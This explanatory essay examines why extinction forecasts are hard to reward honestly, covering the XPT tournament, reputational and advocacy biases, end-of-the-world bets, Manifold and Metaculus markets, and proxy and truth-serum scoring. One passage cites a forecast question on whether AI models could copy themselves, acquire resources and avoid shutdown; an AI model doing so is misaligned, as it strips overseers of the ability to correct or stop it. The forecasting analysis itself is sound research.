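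The safest course for a forecaster's reputation is never to warn of extinction, because people can notice a false alarm but nobody would be left to notice a missed extinction. On most other subjects, the public notices both kinds of mistake.

This incentive should be weaker for catastrophes, because the survivors would remember who had warned them. The XPT's totals for all sources of risk fit this prediction. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters at 1%. For catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' odds were about six times as high as the superforecasters' for extinction, but only 2.5 times as high for catastrophe. But superforecasters may have sincerely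 doubted that any disaster would reach the last few thousand people on remote islands, which would produce the same pattern.

### What a superforecaster's record covers

Superforecasters have more to lose from giving an alarming number than most people do, because they are known for accuracy. But they earned that reputation in tournaments whose question writers, according to Tetlock and colleagues, looked for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. Across more than 400 questions in four years, the winning programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals and the official control group.

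Someone can be excellent at telling a 30% chance from a 60% chance without being able to tell 0.38% from 3%. Tetlock and colleagues accept that superforecasting methods should help less as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping. They add that no one had yet tested whether the programme could produce teams capable of handling extreme risks.

Policy-makers may trust forecasters' track records even on questions that cannot be scored. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether a US president in 2019 would have been more likely to act on warnings of a pandemic if he had seen numerical evidence of the briefers' accuracy. He probably would, and for a pandemic that would be reasonable. A superforecaster's estimate of extinction benefits from the same trust, though the superforecaster has not earned it on similar questions. Superforecasters can also keep that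 trust more easily by giving a number that sounds cautious. Cautious forecasters start from how often something has happened before, and human extinction has never happened, so that number is close to zero.

### Bolder forecasts when nobody will check

Having to wait for feedback can also lead forecasters to make stronger predictions, driven more by theory. Karger and colleagues cite Tetlock's 2005 work on political experts as evidence for this in their 2022 proposal. The effect was greatest among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for experts who explain most things with one big idea.

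In the XPT, the same people made forecasts for near and distant dates. In the 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues report that strong AI-risk proponents were particularly extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. This fits their suggestion that people searched for confirming evidence when they were unlikely to be embarrassed.

This result has several other possible explanations. One is that proponents expected AI to become dangerous only after the short-range questions had closed. Someone who thinks the danger will begin in the 2040s can sincerely give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

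A later project by the institute supports this explanation. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes how 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The groups nearly agreed on whether AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, at 88% and 90%. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. No forecaster will be held to account for a 1,000-year forecast, so if a lack of checking caused the disagreement, it should have been widest there. The 1,000-year question also covered some outcomes short of extinction, such as the death of half of humanity, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, most of the disagreement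 seems to be about when the danger will arrive.

Simple arithmetic could also produce part of the pattern. If someone puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10% and spreads it evenly over the years from 2022, their forecast for 2030 should be about 1.1%. Someone who puts it at 0.38% should forecast about 0.04%. The more worried person's estimate is over 25 times as high at both dates, but the gap is nearly ten percentage points for 2100 and only about one for 2030, so measured in points that person looks extreme only in the long-run forecast.

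If researchers identify proponents by their high long-range estimates, those estimates will look extreme partly because of the selection. Some people will have given an unusually high answer through haste or rounding, and their short-range answers may not share the error.

Distance from feedback also can't explain why the proponents overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, since the organisers could check those guesses during the tournament.

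If a lack of feedback does make people bolder, it should affect sceptics as well. A hedgehog's one big idea might be that predictions of doom always fail, and nothing will stop them from entering 0%. Several superforecasters did enter exactly zero on the XPT's extinction questions. The lack of feedback would then raise some estimates and lower others, widening the gap between the two camps.

Short-term forecasts give little sign that worried experts exaggerated what AI would soon be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Language models scored well above expectations on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the Institute says superforecasters underestimated them more. Either the experts forecast cautiously on questions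 that would be checked, or progress surprised them too.

Both sides can be wrong about most of these checkable questions without losing much standing on the larger one or giving up much of their long-range view. According to Karger, even the most informative question resolving by 2030 was expected to close only about one of the 25 percentage points between the worried group and the sceptics. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent body would find by then that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If one did, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the worried group's.

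### Exaggerating for a cause

Besides wanting to look good, some forecasters want governments to act. Lehmann points out that the usual theory of honest reporting assumes people don't care what others do with their answers. Advisers to policy-makers often care, and may shade their advice to get the decision they think best. He says such cases need different payment schemes from the ones he reviews.

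Extinction forecasters are likely to care a lot about the threats they forecast. In 2022, Karger and colleagues predicted that people who see a threat as imminent would be the most likely to exaggerate it, because they would think the stakes were high enough to justify deception.

Karger and colleagues imagine policy-makers who ignore any risk below 1%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.3% and wants action then has a strong reason to report 1% or more, while one who believes it is 3% can get the same attention by being honest. The threshold therefore gives forecasters with fairly low estimates more reason to exaggerate than it gives those with high ones.

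Exaggeration also has less effect when organisers publish a median. If an AI expert in the XPT believed 10% but reported 50%, the experts' median of 3% would not have moved. Exaggeration could have raised that median only if people who believed less than 3% reported more than 3%. The most committed advocates, whom one would most suspect of exaggerating, were probably above 3% already.

Advocates may also understate a risk in public. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 50% may say 10%, expecting a minister to take that number seriously but dismiss the higher one. It is hard to tell from public estimates whether understatement or overstatement is more common.

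The XPT did not settle whether Karger and colleagues' prediction is right. In 2025 they attributed the extreme long-range forecasts to a biased search for evidence, which is a sincere mistake and so doesn't confirm that anyone exaggerated on purpose. The proponents' misjudgment of other people is weak evidence against deliberate exaggeration, since someone who privately held a low estimate would have had less reason to think others' estimates were high. But an exaggerator might expect others to exaggerate as well.

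In a better test, researchers would tell a random half of the forecasters that policy-makers will see their answers under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. If forecasters worried about extinction gave higher numbers when named, that would suggest advocacy, while lower numbers would probably mean they were protecting their reputations.

### Wanting to look able

Economists have studied forecasters who want others to think them skilled. In 1990 David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model of managers who copy each other's investments to protect their reputations. In the model, able people tend to see the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, so agreeing with others makes a person look able.

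A simplified version shows why feedback matters. In it, half of all forecasters are able, but nobody knows which ones. Able forecasters always reach the right conclusion, while the others effectively toss a coin. One forecaster has publicly called a technology safe. Another privately concludes that it is dangerous and must decide what to say in public.

If the truth never comes out, the audience can judge the forecasters only by their two reports. An audience that takes both reports as honest should think there is a 60% chance that the second forecaster is able if the reports agree, but only a 33% chance if they disagree, because two able forecasters would never disagree. The second forecaster therefore does better by copying the first one's report.

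If the truth comes out, the audience can ignore whether the forecasters agreed and judge them by who was right. A forecaster who was right has a 67% chance of being able, and one who was wrong has no chance. When the two reach conflicting conclusions, each conclusion is equally likely to be true, so the second forecaster's chance of being able will average 33% whichever one they report.

| What the audience learns | Second forecaster copies | Second forecaster is honest |
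|---|---|---|
| Only the two reports | 60% | 33% |
| The reports and the truth | 33% | 33% |

In this example, copying helps someone's reputation only because no feedback will come. In Scharfstein and Stein's model the outcome does become known, but copying can still help. Able managers sometimes make the same unlucky mistake, so a manager who is wrong alongside everyone else looks less incompetent than one who is wrong alone.

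Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters may hide their views even without knowing what others have said. Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation, but an economist's private research points to 6%. If the research deserves as much weight as the common view, the honest forecast is 4%. An audience that hears 4% and assumes honesty will work out that the research pointed to 6%, and will later judge the economist by how close that 6% came to the truth. The economist's own best guess is 4%, so they would rather the audience thought the research had pointed to 4%, and they report 3% to give that impression. A sensible audience will learn to expect this, and the forecasts will then convey only rough information, such as whether the research pointed up or down.

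Forecasters who want to look reliable stay close to the common view, but Ottaviani and Sørensen found that a contest where only the best forecaster wins gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate their differences from it. Most rivals will give numbers near the common view, so a forecaster who says 4% may be competing with many others who gave similar numbers. Saying 5% makes the forecast less likely to be accurate, but leaves fewer rivals to beat if inflation turns out high.

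Reputation's effect on extinction forecasts depends on whose opinion the forecaster cares about. Most superforecasters put the risk well below 1%, so one who privately believes 5% would look more reliable to the others by saying 1%. Few of them have a reason to exaggerate, because no leaderboard will rank their extinction forecasts in time for anyone to win.

AI-safety researchers who care about their colleagues' opinions may feel pressure to move toward that group's higher common estimate. One who believes 0.3% may feel pressure to say 1% or 2%, while one who believes 40% may feel pressure to come down. Researchers who want public attention are in something closer to a contest, since journalists have room for only a few of them. A guest who says 3% is less interesting than one who says 95% or one who calls the whole idea nonsense, so the contest rewards extremes in both directions, and it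 does so immediately.

Lehmann quotes Ottaviani and Sørensen as saying that comparing forecasters with each other might improve accuracy when people can observe the outcome only imperfectly, but adds nothing when the outcome is clear. Reciprocal scoring uses the same idea, but in the XPT it applied only to guesses about other people's answers. Colleagues judge a forecaster's own estimate, so wanting to impress them directly affects the published number.

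It is uncertain how strongly this affected forecasts in the XPT. The institute published medians for each group, and at least one participant recalled that most teammates used anonymous usernames, so a superforecaster who said 5% would have had little to fear from the public. But teammates could still see the answer, and Karger and colleagues had noted before the tournament that even superforecasters struggle to limit excessive conformity in their teams.

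## Do bets and prediction markets on extinction avoid the problem?

People who bet on extinction can avoid the problem that only survivors can be paid by having one side pay in advance. In an ordinary bet the loser pays after the event, which nobody can do after extinction. Here, the person who expects extinction receives money at the start and repays a larger sum if humanity still exists on an agreed date.

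The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan published the terms in January 2017 as *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI, meaning AI that no human controls, has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface by then. Claims and debts pass to heirs, but Yudkowsky's heir owes nothing if they inherited $200 or less from him.

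### The break-even belief

Suppose the believer in doom receives X now and must repay Y in T years if humanity survives. If the interest rate is r, a payment of Y in T years is worth Y / (1 + r)^T today. A believer who puts the risk of extinction at q expects to make that payment with probability 1 − q, so the bet is fair when

X = (1 − q) × Y / (1 + r)^T,

which rearranges to

q = 1 − X(1 + r)^T / Y.

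A bettor should want to receive the money if they think the risk is higher than this, and to pay it if they think the risk is lower. The relevant interest rate for the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet is the rate after inflation, because the repayment rises with prices.

Two later bets used the same design. In April 2024 Vasco Grilo, who guessed that the annual risk of extinction was one in ten million, bet against Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn or his heirs owe €20,000 plus inflation if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500 plus inflation in 2030.

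| Bet | Years | Break-even belief at 0% interest | At 2% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 50% | 35% | 17% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 50% | 46% | 42% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | Just under 4 | 50% | 46% | 42% |

If interest rates after inflation were 5.5%, the break-even belief in the 2017 bet would be about zero, because $100 in the bank would double in 13 years anyway. Caplan calls the bet primarily one that rates will stay below that level. He would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if it did.

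A bet like this shows only which side of the break-even belief each person is on. The XPT medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, are far below every figure in the table, so a typical member of either group would want Caplan's side of the bet.

Even taking the bet is weak evidence of a high estimate of extinction risk. Colbourn gained money for a cause he supports, and both he and Yudkowsky gained publicity for their warnings. Someone who wanted the money or publicity might accept the terms while believing the risk was much lower.

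The believer also has to spend the money early to benefit from it. If Yudkowsky saves his $100 to be sure he can pay the bet, he gains nothing from it if the world ends, and if it doesn't, he probably has to add some of his own money to repay Caplan.

An ordinary bank loan works the same way, since no bank could collect after extinction. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair criticism of someone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years. Someone who puts it at 20% still has an 80% chance of having to repay the loan, and may not think a few good years are worth a ruined old age.

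### Why a 3% risk is too small to bet on

Suppose two people put the risk of extinction over the next four years at 3% and 0.38%. At 4% interest, $100 grows to $116.99 in four years, so borrowing it would cost 17% even with no risk of extinction. The more worried person would agree to repay up to $120.60, and the less worried one would lend for any repayment above $117.43. Both would accept any figure in between, a range of only $3.17.

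As annual interest rates, their limits are 4.8% and 4.1%. Borrowers' rates differ by more than this gap for reasons unrelated to extinction. The borrower may also default, and if the lender thinks there is even a 2.6% chance of that, there is no repayment both would accept.

Default is a serious risk, because a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for repayment. The lender could ask for collateral, but cash in a locked account is useless to someone who wants to spend it before the end. A house would be better collateral, since the borrower could still live in it.

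Longer bets are even less informative. Over 74 years, a 3% risk of extinction raises the fair interest rate from 4% to about 4.04%. A lender's guess about average interest rates until 2100 could easily be wrong by a percentage point, more than 20 times that increase. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because the interest and the possible loss from default grow along with them.

### What an extinction share is worth

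In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the answer to a question. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. The two prices add up to about $1, and people read a "yes" price of 3 cents as a 3% chance. This usually works because a trader who thinks the price is wrong can make money by buying the side they think is underpriced, which moves the price toward that trader's estimate.

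In an extinction market, a "yes" share pays $1 only when nobody is left to collect it. People may still buy one to make a point, or to resell it. A trader might pay 3 cents, wait for alarming news about AI, and sell at 6 cents. The price then depends on how worried traders expect later traders to be. (Some proposed markets use this deliberately, by settling on their own final price.)

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* argues that traders have an incentive to bet on "no" because that bet at least has a chance of profit. If nothing else mattered, they would push the "yes" price to zero, for the same reason that forecasters do best to report zero when only survivors are paid.

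But "no" shares are also a bad investment when the question closes far in the future. At 4% interest, a dollar due in 74 years is worth about 5.5 cents today. A trader who is certain that humanity will survive shouldn't pay more than that for a "no" share if the platform pays no interest on the money it holds.

| Years until the market closes | Most a trader certain of survival should pay for "no" | Annual return from buying "no" at 97 cents |
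|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 cents | 3.1% |
| 4 | 85 cents | 0.8% |
| 24 | 39 cents | 0.13% |
| 74 | 5.5 cents | 0.04% |

If the "yes" price for 2100 is 3 cents, pushing it down to 0.3 cents means buying "no" shares at 97 cents or more and waiting 74 years for a profit of at most 3 cents each. Nobody looking for profit would buy "no", even if the "yes" price were 30 or 90 cents. In a four-year market, buying "no" beats a savings account only when the "yes" price is above about 14 cents.

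The worthlessness of a "yes" share should push its price toward zero, but the long wait for a payout leaves traders with no reason to push it there. A platform could remove the second effect by paying interest on the money it holds. A trader who bought "no" at 97 cents would then earn the usual 4% a year plus the extra 3 cents, so traders would have a reason to keep buying until the price of "yes" fell to zero. With or without interest, the price wouldn't measure how likely traders think extinction is.

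### Extinction markets on Manifold

Manifold is a site where people trade with a play currency called mana, and whoever creates a market writes its rules. Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, says that its AI extinction markets behave more like opinion polls, because "yes" holders would be dead if they won and "no" holders can earn higher annual returns elsewhere. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several of these markets, and a reader's reply calls them "mana-weighted polls". In one market on the list, people bet on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

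As of February 2026, one Manifold market on extinction before 2030 was set to resolve "no" if at least one human is alive on January 1, 2030. The creator intended it to resolve "yes" otherwise, but couldn't promise that anybody would be able to do so. The creator thought of one case in which "yes" holders could collect. If every human had been uploaded to a computer, no biological humans would remain, but the uploaded traders could still spend their mana.

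The comments on this market suggest how high a price can stay when traders would earn little by correcting it. One trader defended a figure of 14%, apparently the price at the time, when the market had about seven years left. Metaculus's forecast of extinction by 2100 was then 1.4%, a tenth of that figure, even though it covered a period about ten times as long. A trader who trusted Metaculus could have bought "no" at 86 cents, but would have earned only about 2.2% a year.

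Another commenter noticed that the price was lower than in a second market on whether AI would wipe out humanity. The prices were inconsistent, because humanity would be extinct if AI wiped it out. In an ordinary market, a trader could buy "yes" on the cheaper, broader question and "no" on the narrower one, and profit whatever happened. With extinction, nobody could collect on the "yes" half of that trade, so the inconsistency can persist.

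Some creators avoid the worthless "yes" share by making the whole market conditional on survival. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* asks what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction, or something worse, by 2075. The creator plans to poll experts in 2100, though one trader has asked how the market should resolve if the creator is dead by then. The price was 38% in September 2025, far above either XPT median. Because the market assumes survival, the prospect of "yes" holders dying can't bias its price, but the long wait still discourages traders from correcting it. A trader sure that the experts would settle on 3% could buy "no" at 62 cents and receive 97 cents in 2100, a return of 0.6% a year. Only a few hundred mana had changed hands, so the 38% may reflect the opinions of a handful of people.

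Other markets are cancelled if humanity goes extinct. In Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong. The market resolves to "N/A" if every human dies within two years of automation. Traders can therefore ignore the risk of extinction, but the price doesn't measure how likely it is.

A market on a smaller disaster could still be settled, because people would survive. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% in March 2025. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where this happened, AI would kill everyone, and that the market covered only the unlikely case where AI killed half a billion people without disrupting Manifold. Someone who shares his view could sincerely give this market a low price and extinction a high probability.

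### Extinction questions on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading shares, and the site publishes a community forecast, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its definition of a human, which the Manifold market for 2030 borrows, covers biological creatures descended from people alive around 2000, or able to have children with them. One such person anywhere in the observable universe is enough for a "no", provided whoever runs Metaculus knows about them. Metaculus could therefore resolve the question "yes" only if it were operating without humans.

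The community forecasts have been low.

| Question | Community forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | 1% | About 1,700 | November 2025 |
| Before 2100, will AI cause the population to fall below 5,000? | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct? | 2% | 142 | October 2025 |
| The same question a year later | 1% | 168 | October 2026 |

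lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, uses the XPT's threshold for extinction, and the answer of 2% falls between the XPT's two medians. will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, asks about the period after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

The forecasts for 2025 appear inconsistent. jzima's question covers extinction from any cause until 2100, yet its forecast was lower than the one for the five years after AGI, a period forecasters expected to begin in the early 2030s. Rounding could explain some of the discrepancy. A commenter on *some global catastrophic risk estimates* attributes such inconsistencies to different users answering each question.

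In late 2023 Metaculus replaced its points with two main scores based on the logarithmic rule. One of them, the Baseline score, gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. If humanity survives, a steady forecast of 3% would earn 95.6, while 0.38% would earn 99.5. A forecaster who believes the risk is 3% could therefore gain about 4 points by entering 0.38%, but would have to wait until 2100 for them. Metaculus also limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so someone who believes the risk is 0.01% has to overstate it tenfold.

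Another Metaculus rule deals with questions that can close early only if the answer is "yes", such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Without this rule, forecasters could score well by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the question's whole planned life and counting the days after an early resolution as zero. Extinction questions can also close early only if the answer is "yes", but the rule would not work for them because no forecasters would be left to score.

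Medals don't reward accuracy any sooner, because a question can't affect a forecaster's accuracy ranking until it resolves. But Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* also lists medals for insightful comments and for writing questions, so a user may earn recognition now for arguing well about extinction, whatever forecast they enter.

One way to check whether Metaculus users understate extinction risk is to estimate it from their forecasts of smaller catastrophes. They have less reason to understate the risk of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, because most of them would survive it. In November 2025 the community gave a 35% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying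 the three gives a 2.6% chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity by 2100. The community also gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of such a collapse, which implies about a 0.6% chance of extinction by this route.

The direct forecasts of 1% and 2% are above 0.6%, so there is no sign here that forecasters shaded them downward. The check is rough, because different people answered each question and only 44 answered the last one. Its last two steps also concern disasters that would kill most of the forecasters, so any downward shading there would lower the 0.6% too.

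## What other ways are there to reward honest extinction forecasts?

Traders in an extinction market may have to wait decades to be paid, and none would survive to collect if extinction occurred. Other schemes avoid this wait by paying forecasters based on something observable sooner, such as the crowd's average forecast, a market's last price or an event in 2030. Each scheme relies on an assumption about how that substitute relates to the real risk, and most of these assumptions are harder to justify for extinction.

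### Scoring forecasts against the crowd's average

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the usual kind of proxy scoring rule, which penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the consensus of the same crowd. Forecasters answer one question, and the organisers can pay them as soon as everyone has answered.

Himmelstein (2021) also considers an "expected Brier score", which averages the Brier scores a forecast would earn under each outcome, weighted by the probability the crowd gives to that outcome. For a forecast p and a crowd average c, it is

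c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so on any one question this version gives forecasters the same incentives as the squared distance.

Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the logarithmic rule can replace the squared distance, which makes a big difference on extinction questions. Unlike the ordinary logarithmic score, a logarithmic proxy score penalizes a forecast of 0% immediately, provided the crowd's average is above zero. The table shows how much worse each forecast scores than the best possible one when the crowd's average is 1%.

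| Forecast | Penalty, squared distance | Penalty, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.38% | 0.00004 | 0.003 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

If a forecaster believes the risk is 1%, the squared rule penalises an answer of 3% about four times as heavily as an answer of 0.01%. The logarithmic rule instead penalises the 0.01% answer about four times as heavily, so organisers who worry about careless near-zero answers should prefer it.

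Under these rules, a forecaster who expects the crowd to be wrong about AI has the same incentive to forecast closer to the consensus as under reciprocal scoring. Lehmann says that Witkowski and his co-authors, who proposed the rules, accept that honesty isn't guaranteed in theory.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, tested their squared version on data from a large geopolitical tournament. When there were few questions, it evaluated forecasters about as well as ordinary proper scores did. Luck has a large effect on ordinary scores in that case, because a good forecaster who says 20% scores badly whenever the event happens. Scoring against the crowd's average removes some of that luck.

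In 2023, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock extended this approach by using proper scores for resolved questions and proxy scores for the rest. Lehmann reports that the combination predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their past record did, especially when few questions had resolved. But the proxy scores alone predicted accuracy extremely well in one of the two datasets and barely at all in the other, and he finds no explanation in the paper for the difference.

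These studies show that proxy scores can help find good forecasters, but not that the scores make people honest, because the forecasters in the old data were competing on real accuracy. Lehmann calls such studies fruitless as tests of incentives, since the forecasts might have been different if the organisers had paid for agreement.

The experiment closest to the extinction problem, *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025) by Atanasov, Karger, Tetlock and three others, compared ways of rewarding forecasts of unlikely events. According to Lehmann, proxy scoring matched the Brier score and made forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking, though he doesn't report how large the improvement was. Since the researchers could measure accuracy, the events must have had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when forecasters know that no answer will arrive.

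The experiment also tested "menus", in which people make a series of yes-or-no choices instead of typing a probability. Menus took twice as long, and more participants dropped out.

Other laboratory work suggests that paying for accuracy can lower people's estimates of how likely rare events are. In *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation*, participants made choices as if rare events were less likely than they were, but overestimated the probabilities when asked for them. Rewarding accurate probabilities reduced the overestimation. If the same bias affects extinction forecasts, unpaid ones may be too high. But the participants had learned about the rare events from experience, which nobody can do with extinction.

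### Scoring language models against each other

*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026) applies the same idea to AI models that make forecasts. Testing a model on past events is risky because its training data may contain the answers, and testing it on future events takes weeks or months. Hege and Kutyniok instead score each model against a combination of the other models' forecasts. These scores correlated strongly with Brier scores on resolved questions. They predicted the models' future performance almost as well as Brier scores did, and varied much less over time.

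Combining the forecasts with a simple mean or median could give poor results. The method that worked consistently was to average the logarithms of the odds and then move the result further from 50% ("extremize" it). Extremizing makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence that points the same way, because together they have more reason for confidence than any one of them.

Extremizing extinction forecasts could recreate the bias that proxy scoring is supposed to remove. The XPT's two medians for AI extinction were 0.38% and 3%. Their simple average is 1.7%, and averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 1.1%. If the organisers then multiplied that average logarithm by 1.5, an arbitrary but moderate amount, the combined forecast would be 0.11%, which is below both medians. That would be the best-scoring answer, so a forecaster who agreed with the AI experts would score worse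 than one who understated the risk.

Extremizing is also harder to justify for extinction, because forecasters have mostly read the same arguments and there is no record of past cases to show how far to extremize.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of people who gave it to the geometric mean of the predicted shares. People earn a separate score for predicting the shares accurately.

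An example shows why honesty can be a forecaster's best strategy. The organisers ask whether the risk of AI extinction by 2100 is at least 1%. Of the people who study the evidence, 60% will privately conclude "yes" if it is worrying, and 20% will if it is reassuring. Everyone initially thinks the two cases are equally likely.

A forecaster who concludes "yes" should think there is a 75% chance that the evidence is worrying and expect 50% of the group to say "yes". For one who concludes "no", both figures should be 33%. If the evidence is worrying, 60% say "yes" but the typical prediction is 42.5%, so "yes" earns ln(0.60/0.425), or 0.34.

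| Answer given | Score if the evidence is worrying | Score if it is reassuring | Average expected by someone who believes "yes" | Average expected by someone who believes "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both types of forecaster do best by answering honestly. A minority answer can also score higher than the majority answer. If 40% say "yes" when people had typically predicted 25%, "yes" scores 0.47 and "no" scores -0.22. This makes the truth serum better than reciprocal scoring for people who know they disagree with most others.

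The example works because everyone starts with the same beliefs and differs only in what they learn. Extinction forecasters start with different beliefs, and Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs often differ widely even in ordinary datasets. In the XPT, strong believers in AI risk overestimated how many others were worried. If their predictions raised the typical prediction for "yes" to 50% when only 40% answered "yes", a "yes" answer would lose 0.22 and a "no" answer would gain 0.18. The worried forecasters might answer honestly the first time, but they would lose money and could learn to say "no".

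The method also needs a large group, with answers sorted into categories. Organisers who want to tell 0.38% from 3% would need several bands of probability, and with 29 AI experts there might be only a handful of answers in each. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used seven bands to ask experts about long-term energy prices. According to Lehmann, experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, earned high scores, while those who expected a rise of 26–50% earned negative ones. He says this makes no sense, since a forecast in the middle can't be worse than the forecasts on both sides of it.

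Nearly all tests of the truth serum use the intimidation method, so they mainly test the effect of telling people that honesty pays. This can work very well. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. Those answering hypothetically said 77%, while those who really had to give the money away gave 44%. A third group, answering hypothetically after being told that honesty paid best, said 47%.

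In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the reassurance and showed people their scores after each question. People claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the scores. But the researchers knew which names were fake. With extinction forecasts, people would learn from such feedback which answers score well, whether or not those answers are true.

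Lehmann also warns that the reassurance may be false, because honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest and all the assumptions hold. The people most likely to join an extinction tournament are among the most likely to have read about these methods and to notice this problem.

The Bayesian market, which Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, is easier to explain. Each person either buys or sells an asset whose value is the share of people who buy it. If 60% buy, it is worth 60 cents. The organiser sets the price so that only people whose honest answer is "yes" expect enough buyers to make buying worthwhile. The market handles only yes-or-no questions, so measuring a probability would take a series of questions asking whether the risk is at least 1%, at least 2%, and so on. Lehmann suggests this for the risk of a major AI crisis, but calls 100 such questions cumbersome and tiring.

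### Paying on a market's last price

A self-resolving market uses its own closing price, instead of the actual outcome, to determine what traders' shares are worth. In the version by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), traders come one at a time and trade with an automated market maker. After each trade, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts 20 trades on average. Nobody knows whose trade will be the last, so nobody can plan to set the final price.

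This fixes both problems with an ordinary extinction market. "Yes" holders can collect their winnings while they are alive, and "no" holders don't have to wait until 2100 for theirs.

Honesty is profitable if later traders are also honest and take earlier trades seriously. Suppose a trader sees a price of 1% and has evidence that the risk is 3%. If later traders infer from the purchase that the buyer had evidence, they will keep that information in the price. They will add evidence of their own, but the first trader can't predict whether it will raise or lower the price, so the best guess for the closing price is 3%. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then approximately the best strategy for a trader who expects the others to be honest.

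If later traders dismiss the purchase as a crank's and push the price back to 1%, the buyer loses money. Lehmann calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the shares a value. Much of the disagreement about AI extinction is over what counts as evidence, whereas traders betting on next month's election have similar ideas about that.

Researchers have run a few tests:

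- Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) had people on Prolific guess the share of black balls in an urn, using play money. The self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But so many participants failed the comprehension check that some may not have realised how their market differed.
- Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market. One closed at a random time, one closed on a fixed date, and one paid out on the average price weighted by trading volume. All three were slightly less accurate than the ordinary market, but the study had only 78 people, and those in the self-resolving markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.
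- Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran an ordinary market on whether psychology studies would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices, and no participant objected. The market got 75% of the answers right, but the traders had expected payment on the real results.

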